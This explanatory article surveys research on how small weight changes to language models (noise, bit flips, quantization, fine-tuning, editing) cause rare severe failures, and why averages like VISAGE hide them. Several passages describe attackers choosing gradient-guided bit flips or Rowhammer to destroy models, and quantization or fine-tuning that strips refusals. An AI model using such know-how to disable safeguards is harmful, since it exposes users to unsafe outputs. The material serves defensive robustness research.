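# Tail risk from small changes to a language model's weights: random perturbation, fine-tuning and model editing

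## What is a small change to a model, and what is its tail risk?

In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024), Yang, Sun and colleagues edited GPT-J, a language model with six billion weights, to add one new fact, that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter. After the edit, the model could no longer produce coherent text. Only 85 of the 21,919 single edits they tried on GPT-J did this much damage, and most of the others did no visible harm.

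A language model predicts text one piece at a time. Its weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training sets to make those predictions good. Most weights are in large matrices. A layer multiplies a table of intermediate results X (its activations) by a weight matrix W and passes the product XW to the next layer. People and hardware still change the weights after training, mostly by small amounts and mostly without trouble. Tail risk is the likelihood and severity of the rare bad outcomes of such changes. The likelihood was about one in 258 for the GPT-J edits.

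### Five ways the weights change

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset, for instance a company's own support conversations. It can move every weight, but a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, is now very common. As Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, set it out, LoRA freezes W and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + AB

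Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and A and B share an inner dimension (the rank) of 8. Then A and B together have 65,536 trained numbers, while W has 16.8 million. The product AB is the same size as W, so adding it generally changes every weight in W.

Model editing tries to change a single fact in a model. The editor chooses a subject, a relation and a new object (such as "Twitter", "was acquired by" and "Elon Musk"), and an algorithm computes a weight change that makes the model complete the sentence with that object. ROME, the method used in the GPT-J case, adds a rank-one matrix (one column times one row) to the weights of a single layer.

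Quantization saves memory by storing each weight with fewer bits. *Rotated Robustness* (Liu and Chen, 2026) uses an 8-bit scheme that divides a weight w by a scale s, converts the result to a whole number q between −128 and 127, and later uses s × q in place of w. With s = 0.01, a weight of 0.1234 becomes q = 12, and the model then uses 0.12.

Hardware faults can flip one of those stored bits. In binary, 12 is 00001100. Flipping the last bit changes 12 to 13 and the weight from 0.12 to 0.13, which is hardly worse than the rounding. Flipping the first bit, which counts for −128, changes 12 to −116 and the weight to −1.16. Cosmic radiation or too low a supply voltage can cause such flips by accident. An attacker can cause them with Rowhammer, which repeatedly activates rows of memory until cells in nearby rows change.

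Researchers also add noise deliberately to test how robust a model is. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) draw a random direction, rescale it so that its part in each layer has the same norm as that layer's weights, and move the model some fraction of the way along it. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) simply add to every weight an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

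### How data and seeds become weight changes

A different training set, or a different random seed, is not itself a change to the weights, but it turns into one. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, write training as one map applied again and again:

θ₁ = T(θ₀; ξ₁), θ₂ = T(θ₁; ξ₂), and so on up to the final weights.

Here θ₀ is the starting point and ξ stands for everything random in a step, such as which examples land in the batch and small irregularities in the hardware's arithmetic. Swapping one example or shuffling the data differently slightly changes the direction of some step, and every later step then starts from different weights. With LoRA, the seed also sets some of the starting weights. In the fine-tuning runs in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026), it fixed both the order of the data and the starting values of one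 of the two adapter matrices.

How far such differences grow depends heavily on whether training starts from scratch or from a pre-trained network. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) describes multiplying one randomly chosen weight by 1.001 early in a long training run from scratch. The resulting network disagreed with the one trained without this change on 5.14% of predictions, almost as much as two networks trained with different seeds (5.19%). Kwok and colleagues found pre-trained networks to be orders of magnitude more stable, so one should not apply the 5% figure to fine-tuning. They also found that stability varied greatly between tasks and that more pre-training sometimes reduced it.

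### The harm score and its distribution

All the weights of the original model form a vector θ. A change to them is a vector ε of the same length, and the changed model has weights θ + ε. In fine-tuning, ε is the final weights minus the starting ones. The harm score H(θ + ε) is the changed model's score on a fixed test, where higher is worse. When ε is random, the harm score is also random and has a distribution.

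That distribution depends on the rule that generates ε. The rule might be to pick one of a given set of 21,919 edits with equal probability, to flip each stored bit with a given small probability, or to fine-tune on a given dataset with a new random seed. A model's tail risk is defined only for a particular rule, and may be low under one rule and high under another.

Suppose a team fine-tunes a model ten times, changing only the seed, and takes H to be the percentage of harmful requests that each resulting model fulfils. The (invented) results, sorted, are

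1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 80.

The mean is 10, though none of the ten models scores close to that. A second team whose ten models all score 10 would report the same mean but have a different problem. A quantile is the smallest value that a given share of outcomes does not exceed. *SHARP* (2026) uses the same definition but calls it value at risk, the term from finance. In the list, the 50% quantile is 2, the 90% quantile is 4 and the 95% quantile is 80, so a quantile can also miss the disaster if its level is too low. The tail is the set of outcomes beyond a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 50, it contains one outcome in ten, with a severity of 80.

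### Scores that stand in for H

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gave to each successive piece of the text. A perplexity of 50 is roughly the uncertainty of a random guess among 50 options. GPT-J's perplexity was 50 before editing and more than 184,000 after the worst single edit.

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. Peng and colleagues measured it by searching the answers to 80 such requests for typical refusal phrases. This method is fast but crude, because any answer without those phrases counts as compliance, even gibberish.

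Multiple-choice accuracy is the share of questions on which the model gives the correct option the highest probability. With four options, random guessing scores about 25%.

The same damage can affect these scores by very different amounts. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set two weights of OLMo-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, to zero. Perplexity rose from 9.6 to 42,024. Accuracy on a set of school science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, because picking among four fixed answers is much easier for a model than writing a sentence.

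### Which change, which prompt, which answer

A single harm figure usually mixes three sources of chance: the change ε, the choice of test prompts, and the sampling of the answer. A model normally draws each next word at random from its predicted probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at temperature zero the model always picks the most likely word.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, separated the randomness of training from the randomness of answering. They fine-tuned small models with five seeds each and gave them all the same 440 harmful requests. At temperature zero, only the seed could cause differences between the five. At temperature 0.7, the two sources of randomness compounded, and in the most extreme case the same recipe gave a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82 depending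 on the seed.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses the law of total variance to split the noise in a test score into a part from the questions and a part from the sampled answers, and names the training seed as a further source. Applying the law twice gives all three parts. If h is the harm of one answer and x the prompt, then

Var(h) = Var[E(h | ε)] + E[Var(E(h | ε, x) | ε)] + E[Var(h | ε, x)].

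The three terms come from the change, the prompt and the answer, in that order. E(h | ε) is the harm score H(θ + ε) that one would get with unlimited prompts and answers, so a tail over weight changes affects only the first term. The usual error bar on a benchmark omits that term. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimate the error from the choice of questions at ±3.4 points on their 1,000-question test, but the same recipe run with three different seeds scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4.

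The sources of variance have no fixed ranking. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), which compares 12 models on ten creative prompts, the prompt accounts for 36% of the variance in originality but only 4% in fluency.

Other papers also use the phrase "tail risk" for each source separately. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) studies rare prompts that bring out severe behaviour, and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) studies rare harmful answers to one given prompt. In both, the weights stay fixed. A model's behaviour can vary even when its weights do not change. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that for Llama 3.1 8B, the rate at which decisions to refuse flipped between repeated runs rose from 5.1% at temperature zero to 23.6% at temperature one.

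Confusing the sources has practical consequences. Suppose 1,000 edited models each receive 1,000 harmful requests, and 1% of the million answers are harmful. Every model might have given ten harmful answers, or ten models might have complied with every request while the other 990 complied with none. The pooled rate is the same, but a brief test of each model before release would find the ten bad models in the second case, while in the first it would give no reason to prefer one model over another.

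### Small in what sense?

The usual measure of a change's size is its norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of ε. When ε has billions of entries, its norm can be large even if each entry is small. Normal noise with standard deviation σ on d weights has a norm of about σ√d. For a model with 7.6 billion weights, σ = 0.003 gives a norm of roughly 260, even though hardly any weight moves by more than 0.01. The flipped bit in the quantization example has a norm of 1.28, so the noise is about 200 times larger by this measure.

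A larger change is not necessarily more harmful. Chen and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B kept an average safety score of at least 0.9 under noise with σ = 0.003. Subramanian and colleagues set a single weight of another model, Mistral-7B, to zero. Its perplexity became infinite and its accuracy on science questions dropped from 80.3% to 25.6%. That weight was one of the "super weights" that earlier work had located by looking for extreme activations. When they zeroed the two largest weights in each of five other models, they found no measurable effect.

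"Small" can also mean that few weights change, but the number of weights, like the norm, doesn't determine the effect on the model. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights of OLMo-1B raised its accuracy from 60.7% to 64.2% in a single run, whereas training the same number of super weights lowered it to 26.3%, about the level of guessing. LoRA changed every weight in the matrices it was applied to and reached 66.9%.

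A change can also be small in the sense that few numbers are trained, even if many weights change. Morris and colleagues trained just 13 numbers, which fixed matrices spread across the layers of a 7.6-billion-weight Qwen model, so very many weights changed slightly. The model's score on school maths problems rose from 76% to 91%. Elsewhere in the same paper the untrained model starts from 88%, so the size of the gain depends on the test set-up.

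Finally, a change can be small because it uses few training examples. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites earlier findings that fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples can severely degrade a model's safety. The size of the update also depends on the learning rate and on how many times training goes over the examples.

### Random, ordinary and adversarial changes

The direction of a change matters as well as its size, and depends on who or what makes the change. Stray bit flips and added noise are random, with nothing steering them towards or away from harm. Ordinary fine-tuning has a purpose, such as better answers about tax law, and its direction comes from the training data. The random seed also affects the update, but the direction is not effectively random, so evidence about noise may not apply to fine-tuning.

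An adversary looks for the direction of weight change that does the most damage. Chen and colleagues compared random directions with the worst one they could find at the same norm. Within a certain radius, moving the weights in random directions left test scores nearly unchanged, but even a short move in the worst direction destroyed the model's abilities. Liu and Chen similarly distinguish random bit flips in hardware from those an attacker chooses by using the model's gradients to find its most vulnerable bits.

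For random and ordinary changes, we can ask how likely H(θ + ε) is to exceed some threshold. For an adversary who can choose ε, the relevant quantity is the largest H they can reach, because they will pick the rare bad case deliberately. A one-in-a-million failure may be tolerable as an accident but still exploitable by an attacker who knows which change causes it.

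## What do average robustness scores report, and what can they hide?

In 2024 Peng and colleagues measured how far they could randomly change a chat model's weights before the model stopped refusing harmful requests. They summarized the result as one average, called VISAGE. Researchers still use it. For example, *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports VISAGE scores of 31.81 for BECON, a training method meant to protect models against harmful fine-tuning, and 18.75 for Booster, a rival method.

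### From a random direction to a safety basin

The procedure has three steps.

1. Draw a random direction d and rescale it to the norm of each layer's weights θᵢ, which turns layer i's part into (dᵢ / ‖dᵢ‖) × ‖θᵢ‖. Without the rescaling, the same random numbers could swamp a layer with small weights and barely touch one with large weights.
2. Build the models θ + αd at 20 steps between α = −0.5 and α = 0.5. At α = 0.1, the change to each layer has a tenth of that layer's norm.
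3. Give every one of these models the same 80 harmful requests and record the percentage it fulfils.

Peng and colleagues did this with four open chat models of seven or eight billion weights. In all four, harmful compliance stayed close to the original model's level for some distance on either side of α = 0, then rose almost in a single step. They named the flat region the safety basin. In contrast, LLaMA2-7B-chat's ability scores on three school and university subjects drifted gradually as α changed, and its best algebra score came at weights slightly away from the original ones.

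The basin can be asymmetric even along a single line. Along one random direction, LLaMA2 still refused to write a tutorial on computer viruses at α = 0.25 but began one in fluent English at α = −0.25. It produced gibberish at both ends of the line.

### What goes into the VISAGE score

Write H(α) for the percentage of harmful requests that the model at position α fulfils. Then

VISAGE = E[100 − H(α)], with α uniform between −0.5 and 0.5, subject to H(α) < 100.

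The score also averages over random directions, and a higher score means a safer neighbourhood. Read literally, the condition at the end excludes every perturbed model that fulfilled all the requests from the average, and those models are the worst outcomes.

To decide how many directions to use, Peng and colleagues drew eight for LLaMA2, by which point the running average had settled. The average of three was already close to the final value, so they used three from then on. LLaMA3-8B ranked first (90.40), followed by LLaMA2-7B (85.32), Mistral-7B v0.2 (82.04) and Vicuna-7B v1.5 (77.37). LLaMA3 had no system prompt, the standing instruction placed before a conversation, so they used LLaMA2's. Without a system prompt, an earlier Mistral version's score fell from 74.11 to 20.78. Another table in the paper lists Vicuna at 73.26, a difference larger than the gap between LLaMA2 and Mistral.

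VISAGE was meant to predict how much safety a model would lose in fine-tuning, but the test of this was limited to two models, LLaMA2 and Vicuna. After training on ten harmful examples, LLaMA2 fulfilled 85.2% of 520 harmful requests and Vicuna 89.2%. After 100 examples, the figures were 95.4% and 96.7%. LLaMA2, which had the higher VISAGE score, stayed slightly safer, but both models had lost nearly all their refusals, and a random guess would rank two models correctly half the time.

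The stability test has a different weakness. If bad directions are rare, the draws will resemble one another and the running average will settle anyway. If one direction in 100 had no basin at all, LLaMA2's score would fall by less than one point, and eight draws would miss every such direction about 92% of the time. The sixty perturbed models lie on just three lines, so they sample far fewer than sixty directions.

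An average over random directions also does not show how a model responds to movement in any particular direction. *AsFT* (2025), a study of safety during fine-tuning, found that a model tolerates much less movement along the direction of harmful fine-tuning than along the direction of its safety training. Chen and colleagues' later definition of a basin is an average too, because it uses the expected score under normally distributed noise.

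### Two models with the same mean

In a hypothetical example, two models are each perturbed 100 times. Model A fulfils 2% of harmful requests after every perturbation. Model B fulfils no harmful requests after 98 of the perturbations and all of the requests after the other two.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean harm | 2% | 2% |
| 99% quantile of harm | 2% | 100% |
| Perturbed models with harm above 50% | 0 | 2 |
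| VISAGE over all perturbed models | 98 | 98 |
| VISAGE without complete failures | 98 | 100 |

The means are equal, so a plain average can't distinguish the models. If the condition H < 100 is taken literally, B ranks higher because its two disasters no longer count. A small sample would usually favour B too, since three random perturbations would miss both disasters about 94% of the time and make B look perfect.

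### Averages over tasks

Averaging over tasks creates the same ambiguity. A model that loses five points on each of 16 tasks has the same average drop as one that loses 80 points on a single task and none on the other 15.

Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, studied how losses spread. They applied seven kinds of damage to eight models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. Four kinds were random: adding noise, zeroing weights, silencing neurons and removing layers. The other three were the compression methods Wanda, SparseGPT and GPTQ. Wanda and SparseGPT prune a model by setting its less important weights to zero. GPTQ quantizes a model by rounding its weights, adjusting those not yet rounded to compensate for the errors. The models answered questions from 16 tasks, each in four answer formats.

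Their model of the damage is simple. Let c be the share of a task's above-chance accuracy that survives. Then

c ≈ exp(−n × h),

where h is the strength of the damage, the same for all tasks, and n is the fragility of the task in a given format. With h = 0.7, a robust task with n = 0.5 keeps 70% of its accuracy and a fragile one with n = 2 keeps 25%. The average, about 48%, describes neither.

Tasks failed in largely the same order whatever the damage. The median correlation of task fragilities was 0.90 between two kinds of random damage to the same model, and 0.875 between random damage and compression. Tasks tended to fail early when the undamaged model only narrowly preferred the right answer, but format mattered even more. Writing the answer twice, separated by a comma, was about eight times as fragile as choosing it from a list, mostly because the damaged models broke the template.

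Because the order is so regular, researchers can use an average to recover some of the detail it hides. Wang and Bagci estimated h from four tasks on a compressed model, then combined it with fragilities measured under random damage to predict accuracy on the other twelve tasks. The median error was 0.11 to 0.12, about half the error from assuming that every task declines equally.

But Wang and Bagci also compared pairs of runs that had the same model, questions, and kind and strength of damage, and differed only in the random seed of the damage. Accuracy on a given task and format still differed by a median of 11.7 percentage points. This result was exploratory and comes mostly from models that had already lost a substantial part of their ability, so differences this large shouldn't be expected from slight changes. It does show that the shared order, which they computed from scores averaged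 over three seeds, describes typical damage.

The order has other limits. Under GPTQ compression, it was reasonably similar to the order under random damage to the same model, but it hardly carried over from one model to another (median correlation 0.095). For long answers, such as worked mathematics and code, only 10 of 16 combinations of task and model kept their place, short of the 12 the researchers had required. None of the 16 tasks measured refusal, so the order can't be used to predict when safeguards fail.

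Studies also disagree about which facts damage removes first. Wang and Bagci found that it removes rare answers before common ones. Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, found that compression reduced accuracy by a larger proportion on popular facts than on obscure ones. But Wu and colleagues grouped facts by how well known the subject is, whereas Wang and Bagci counted how often the answer appears in a large collection of training text. Facts about capital cities were more likely to survive when the capital's name was common, but not when the country was mentioned often. Wang and Bagci also counted only facts that the undamaged model knew, which seems the better test of what damage removes.

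### Answers that change while accuracy does not

Even on a single task, many answers can change while the score barely does. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, compared the answers of original models and their quantized copies question by question. They counted an answer as flipped if it went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Across six quantization schemes and seven tasks, accuracy changed by at most 2%, while up to 13.6% of answers flipped.

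Gains and losses can cancel because a small disturbance changes wrong answers more often than right ones, which compensates for the changed wrong answers that land on another wrong option. Wrong answers change more often because models are less confident in them. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the gap in probability between Llama2-70B's top two options was 0.758 when its answer was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. In one 4-bit copy of Llama2-13B, 8.7% of the right answers and 16.9% of the wrong ones changed. At these rates, a model that got 400 questions right on an imaginary test of 1,000 four-option questions would lose 35 right answers. It would also change 101 wrong answers, and about a third of those, 34, would become right. Accuracy would go from 40.0% to 39.9%, although 69 answers would have switched between right and wrong.

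Dutta and colleagues point out that perplexity can hide changes in the same way, because the score may not change if a compressed model gives some words a higher probability and others a lower one.

They proposed reporting a distance from the original model alongside accuracy, and suggested the flip rate and KL divergence, which compares the two models' predicted probabilities. KL divergence is itself usually an average over words, so two copies with the same KL can differ in how many words change. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, counted how often the most likely next word changed in 802 compressed or perturbed copies of 19 models. For small changes, KL grows roughly with the square of the disturbance, but the number of changed words grows only in proportion to it, and so roughly with the square root of KL. Suppose one copy has a KL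 of 0.01 at every word, and another has 0.04 at a quarter of the words and zero at the rest. Both average 0.01, but the average square root is 0.1 for the first and 0.05 for the second, so one would expect about half as many changed words in the second.

Felicio found that total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, avoids most of this problem. The median ratio of the rate of changed words to total variation was 1.05. When Felicio compared compressed copies across different models and texts, the copy with more changed words had the better KL score in 11% of cases and the better total variation score in 1%.

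However, a high flip rate does not prove harm. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) made 8-bit copies of three small chat models, a mild change that barely affected their likelihood on ordinary text. Between 3% and 10% of the answers to harmful requests still changed from compliant to non-compliant or the reverse. The overall compliance rate moved by about one percentage point at most, which is compatible with no change. Here, the average was a better guide to overall safety than a list of changed answers, which would have raised a false alarm.

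### Steady scores, weaker safeguards

It is more serious when a model's overall score holds steady but the model refuses fewer harmful requests. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, looked for such cases among 51 combinations of model and number format. In nine of them, text quality improved or stayed within two points of the original, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. Seven of the nine were among the 11 copies made with GPTQ or AWQ, another popular 4-bit method. There were no such cases in the milder formats, at five bits and above, where refusal rates changed by less than three points. Kadadekar tested models of up to seven billion weights and used other language models to judge the answers, although a second judge changed none of the nine classifications.

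*The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (Twagirayezu and Mitra, 2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B kept its exam accuracy best among the general-purpose models after 4-bit quantization, but also refused much less often. Its score on open-ended health conversations fell by 3% overall but by 26.8% on emergencies. There were only 19 emergency conversations, too few to support a firm conclusion.

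In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) use the title phrase for this kind of uneven loss. They found no clear unevenness when Qwen3-4B answered multiple-choice questions, but it appeared when the model had to write its answers.

| Study | Model and format | Overall measure | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadadekar | Llama 3.2 1B, GPTQ | Text quality up 8.5 points | Refusals down 68.2 points |
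| Kadadekar | Mistral 7B, AWQ | Text quality down 1.5 points | Refusals down 15.9 points |
| Twagirayezu and Mitra | Qwen2.5-7B, 4-bit GPTQ | Medical exam accuracy from 29.7% to 29.2% | Refusal rate down by 17.8% of its original value |
| Agnihotri and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, 4-bit | Instruction following from 83.3% to 82.3% | Compliance with deceptive requests from 42.7% to 53.7% |

The results in the last row are uncertain because Agnihotri and colleagues used 300 prompts per test and a single seed, and gave no confidence intervals. If we treat the answers before and after quantization as independent samples, the margin of error on the difference is about eight points for deception, so the 11-point rise is probably real. Fulfilled unsafe requests also rose, from 14.7% to 19.0%, but the margin there is about six points, so that rise could be noise. The general scores did not all hold steady,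 since success on ordinary user requests fell by 8.3 points.

The choice of test mattered even more for a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B. The 4-bit copy gained three points on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness, while its success at writing code fell from 41.5% to 9.2%. The share of unsafe requests it appeared to fulfil rose by 21 points, but 42% of its answers on that test were repetitive nonsense.

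An average safeguard score can hide changes that offset each other. Wu and colleagues found that a compressed model's overall bias score could stay level while its preference for stereotypes rose for some demographic groups and fell for others.

In Kaya's main experiment, the 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B fulfilled 34.8% of a set of jailbreak prompts, requests worded to get around a model's safeguards, compared with 45.0% for the original. Qwen2.5-3B shifted in the opposite direction. When Kaya supplied the opening words of a compliant answer, the 4-bit copy went on to produce harmful content in 24.2% of cases, compared with 18.0% for the original. To test whether any change of that size could have caused these shifts, Kaya shuffled the rounding errors or replaced them with random noise of the same size. These versions moved the models' results by up to several points in either direction, but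 their average effect was close to zero, so an average over random changes would not have revealed either shift. Reversing the sign of the actual rounding error reversed the estimated shift.

This conflicts less than it first appears to with Felicio's finding that standard compression methods disturb a model's word choices much as random noise does. That finding concerns how many choices change, whereas Kaya measured whether the changes add up in one direction.

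### When the average is enough

Averages have advantages. A model's VISAGE score takes little compute, about 4,800 short answers (three directions, 20 positions and 80 requests), and Peng and colleagues got the same ranking of models whether they moved the weights along one random direction or across a plane of two. An average may well be enough for choosing the model that typically holds up better under random damage.

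A plain average also limits how common severe failures can be. Harm can't be negative, so by Markov's inequality, if the mean harm is 2%, at most 2% of perturbed models can fulfil every request, and at most 4% can fulfil half or more. This bound is weak unless the mean is very low. With a mean of 15%, up to 15 in 100 models could fail completely. The bound holds only if the average includes the models that fail completely.

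How much the tail matters depends partly on how many separate changes reach users. If thousands of servers each have their own random memory errors, and the harms add up, the total will be close to the number of servers times the mean, so models A and B are about equally bad. But if one person makes a 4-bit copy and a million people download it, they all get the same change. With model A, they get a model that fulfils 2% of harmful requests. With model B, they most likely get one that fulfils none, but there is a 2% chance that they all get a model with no safeguards left.

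## How often does random damage to the weights wreck a model?

The clearest evidence comes from Liu and Chen, who randomly damaged 500 copies of the same small model. They used OPT-125M, an open language model with 125 million weights, and stored the weights of its linear layers as 8-bit integers. In each trial, every stored bit had a 3 in 10,000 chance of flipping, and only the random seed changed between trials. The undamaged model has a perplexity of about 25. Most damaged copies stayed near that, but 26 of the 500 (5.2%) went above 100, which Liu and Chen count as a catastrophic failure, and the worst reached 6,442.

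Each trial flipped about 200,000 bits, changing roughly one weight in 400. The number of flips varies by less than 1% from seed to seed, so whether a copy works normally or is useless must depend on which bits flip.

### Tracing a collapse to one bit

For some of the failed trials, Liu and Chen narrowed the flipped bits down to those responsible, then flipped these one at a time in an undamaged copy of the model. In OPT-125M, flipping just the first bit of one weight raised perplexity from 25 to 2,480. They call such bits single points of failure, and also found them in Llama-2-7B, where perplexity rose from 5.2 to about 21,800, and Qwen2.5-7B, where it rose from 6.1 to about 428,000.

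The arithmetic of a linear layer explains how one bit can do this. Each output is a sum of activations times weights:

yₖ = x₁W₁ₖ + x₂W₂ₖ + x₃W₃ₖ + …

If a fault changes the weight Wⱼₖ by ΔW, only one term changes, and the output is off by

Δyₖ = xⱼ × ΔW.

The same weight error therefore does more damage where the activation xⱼ is large. Each position j in the list of activations is called a channel, and language models often have a few channels with far larger values than the rest. In OPT-125M, the traced faults all hit weights that multiply channel 706 of one layer. Activations there reach about 6, while those in the surrounding channels mostly stay between −0.2 and 0.2. In the earlier quantization example, flipping the first bit changed a weight by 1.28, which would shift the output by as much as 7.7 on channel 706 but by at most 0.26 on an ordinary channel.

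The equation covers only one layer, and later layers may dampen or amplify the error, so a large activation makes a collapse possible but not certain. In Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, the weight whose change caused the collapse multiplied the channel with the highest peak activation in its layer, out of 4,096 and 3,584 channels. In OPT-125M, the channel ranked second of 768. Three randomly chosen weights would almost never all multiply such high-ranking channels, but three cases can't prove that every collapse starts this way.

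The failure rate also gives a rough idea of how many fatal bits a model has. If any one of K bits is enough to wreck it, and each flips with probability p, then

P(failure) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, which is close to K × p when the result is small.

For OPT-125M, a failure rate of 5.2% and p = 0.0003 give a K of about 180, out of 680 million bits. This estimate assumes that a single bit caused each collapse, which Liu and Chen checked only for representative collapses.

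### Weights that create the outliers

Super weights, such as those that Subramanian and colleagues set to zero, produce the extreme activations, so zeroing one removes a large value on which the model relies. Liu and Chen's fatal weights multiply an extreme activation that already exists, so flipping a bit in one adds a large value that shouldn't be there.

Subramanian and colleagues ran 1,000 text samples through OLMo-1B to check whether the location of super weights depends on the text. The same nine weights produced the largest spikes every time. Zeroing the model's known super weights multiplied its perplexity by 3,663. But even if a fault in any of the nine would wreck the model, a fault in one randomly chosen weight out of 1.28 billion has about a 1 in 140 million chance of hitting one of them.

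Models also differ in how much they depend on one channel. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares Llama-3.1-8B with LLaDA-8B, a model that writes text by filling in blanks over several passes. Removing the strongest channel made LLaDA repeat itself whatever the prompt, but lowered Llama's accuracy only slightly on a small set of school maths problems. In LLaDA, one channel is up to five times as strong as the next, while no channel dominates in Llama. Even so, Llama models aren't safe. Subramanian and colleagues collapsed the closely related Llama-3-8B by zeroing its super weights.

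### Spreading one channel over many

If an overloaded channel is the problem, one remedy is to spread its contents over many channels before they meet the weights. Liu and Chen do this with a rotation, a matrix Q that preserves lengths and for which QQᵀ is the identity matrix. Then

XW = X(QQᵀ)W = (XQ)(QᵀW).

The layer stores QᵀW in place of W and rotates its input while the model runs. Its output stays the same apart from rounding.

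They build Q from small steps that each mix two channels. One step turns the pair (a, 0) into (a/√2, a/√2). A further step spreads the value over four channels, at a/2 each. After nine steps, an activation of 6 becomes 512 values of about 0.27, hardly more than an ordinary activation, so a flipped bit does proportionally less damage. The most active channels get the most steps. The calculation holds for one channel at a time, but contributions from several channels can add up in the same place, so the rotation doesn't guarantee a limit on the error.

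Liu and Chen then ran 1,000 random trials on each of four models, again flipping 3 bits in 10,000.

| Model | Failures without rotation | Worst perplexity | Failures with rotation | Worst perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2 | 226 | 0 | 15.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | 153 | 0 | 12.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 934 | 0 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34 | 32,500 | 0 | 8.4 |

A small risk could remain even after 1,000 trials with no failures, and OPT-125M was not among the four models tested. QuaRot, a generic rotation that other researchers designed for quantization, also had no failures, so these trials support rotation in general rather than Liu and Chen's particular version.

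Liu and Chen's experiments with deliberately chosen bits are better evidence for the mechanism. The two 7B models usually survived 15 million random flips, but an attacker who used gradients to pick the bits needed 2 to 18 flips to push an unprotected model's perplexity above 100. The rotation raised this to at least 79 flips. Liu and Chen also tested a version that used the same amount of mixing but assigned it to channels at random. After 100 chosen flips, Llama-2-7B's perplexity was 181,000 in that version and 5.3 when the most active channels got the most mixing.

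The protection slows prompt processing by 5% to 14%. It also covers only the linear layers, so a bit flip in a normalization layer or a quantization scale could still do harm.

### Why the number format matters

Three flipped bits in 10,000 is a stress test, well above the typical error rates for real hardware that Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026) list in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*. Those rates range from 10⁻¹²–10⁻¹¹ for error-correcting memory in data centres to 10⁻⁵ for systems exposed to radiation. By the formula above, Qwen2.5-7B has about 115 fatal bits, so its chance of failure would be about 0.1% at the radiation rate and at most about one in a billion at the data-centre rates.

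These estimates apply only to 8-bit integers, where a flip changes a weight by at most 128 steps. Floating-point formats store a number as a sign, a fraction and an exponent, and a flip in the exponent multiplies or divides the number. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, flipping the top exponent bit turns a weight of 0.02 into about 7 × 10³⁶. In float16, which has a shorter exponent, the result is about 1,300. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) found that models recover best from flips in integer formats, followed by float16, float32 and bfloat16.

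Every floating-point weight has a top exponent bit, so a model with seven billion such weights has up to seven billion dangerous bits rather than a hundred or so. At an error rate of 10⁻⁹, about seven of them would flip. This roughly fits what Wen and colleagues saw in models that write code. Up to that rate, the faulty answers were mostly fluent but illogical, and above it they were all strings of nonsense. However, the researchers averaged only ten trials per setting, and these proportions are of faulty answers only, so they don't show how often the models failed.

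Huang and colleagues' results show that an average can hide a large loss caused by a few of the flips. They flipped one bit at a time in three models with roughly four to nine billion weights, repeated this ten times for each question in 13 sets of tasks, and reported mean accuracy. When they flipped a bit in an intermediate result while Phi-3.5-mini was reading the prompt, its accuracy on yes/no questions fell from 84.0% to 82.7%. When they always flipped the top exponent bit, accuracy was only 62.8%, but it stayed above 80% for the other positions they tried. The top exponent bit is one of 16 positions, so a 21-point loss from flipping it lowers the average by 1.3 points, which accounts for the entire overall drop.

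Flipping two bits in the same weight instead of one doubles the chance of hitting the top exponent bit, and it roughly doubled the loss in accuracy. Phi's mean accuracy over all 13 tasks was 65.5% without faults, 64.0% after one flip in a weight and 61.9% after two.

### Faults in weights and faults in computation

A flipped bit in a stored weight can affect every word the model produces until someone reloads it. A fault in the computation corrupts only one intermediate result, although its effects may persist through the text already written. Huang and colleagues' three models solved 42.4% of one set of programming problems without faults. When a fault struck while the models were reading the prompt, they solved 40.2% after a computation fault and 38.2% after a weight fault. On yes/no questions, where the first word settles the answer, computation faults did more harm than weight faults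 when they struck as the model produced that word. Accuracy was 79.5% with a computation fault and 83.1% with a weight fault.

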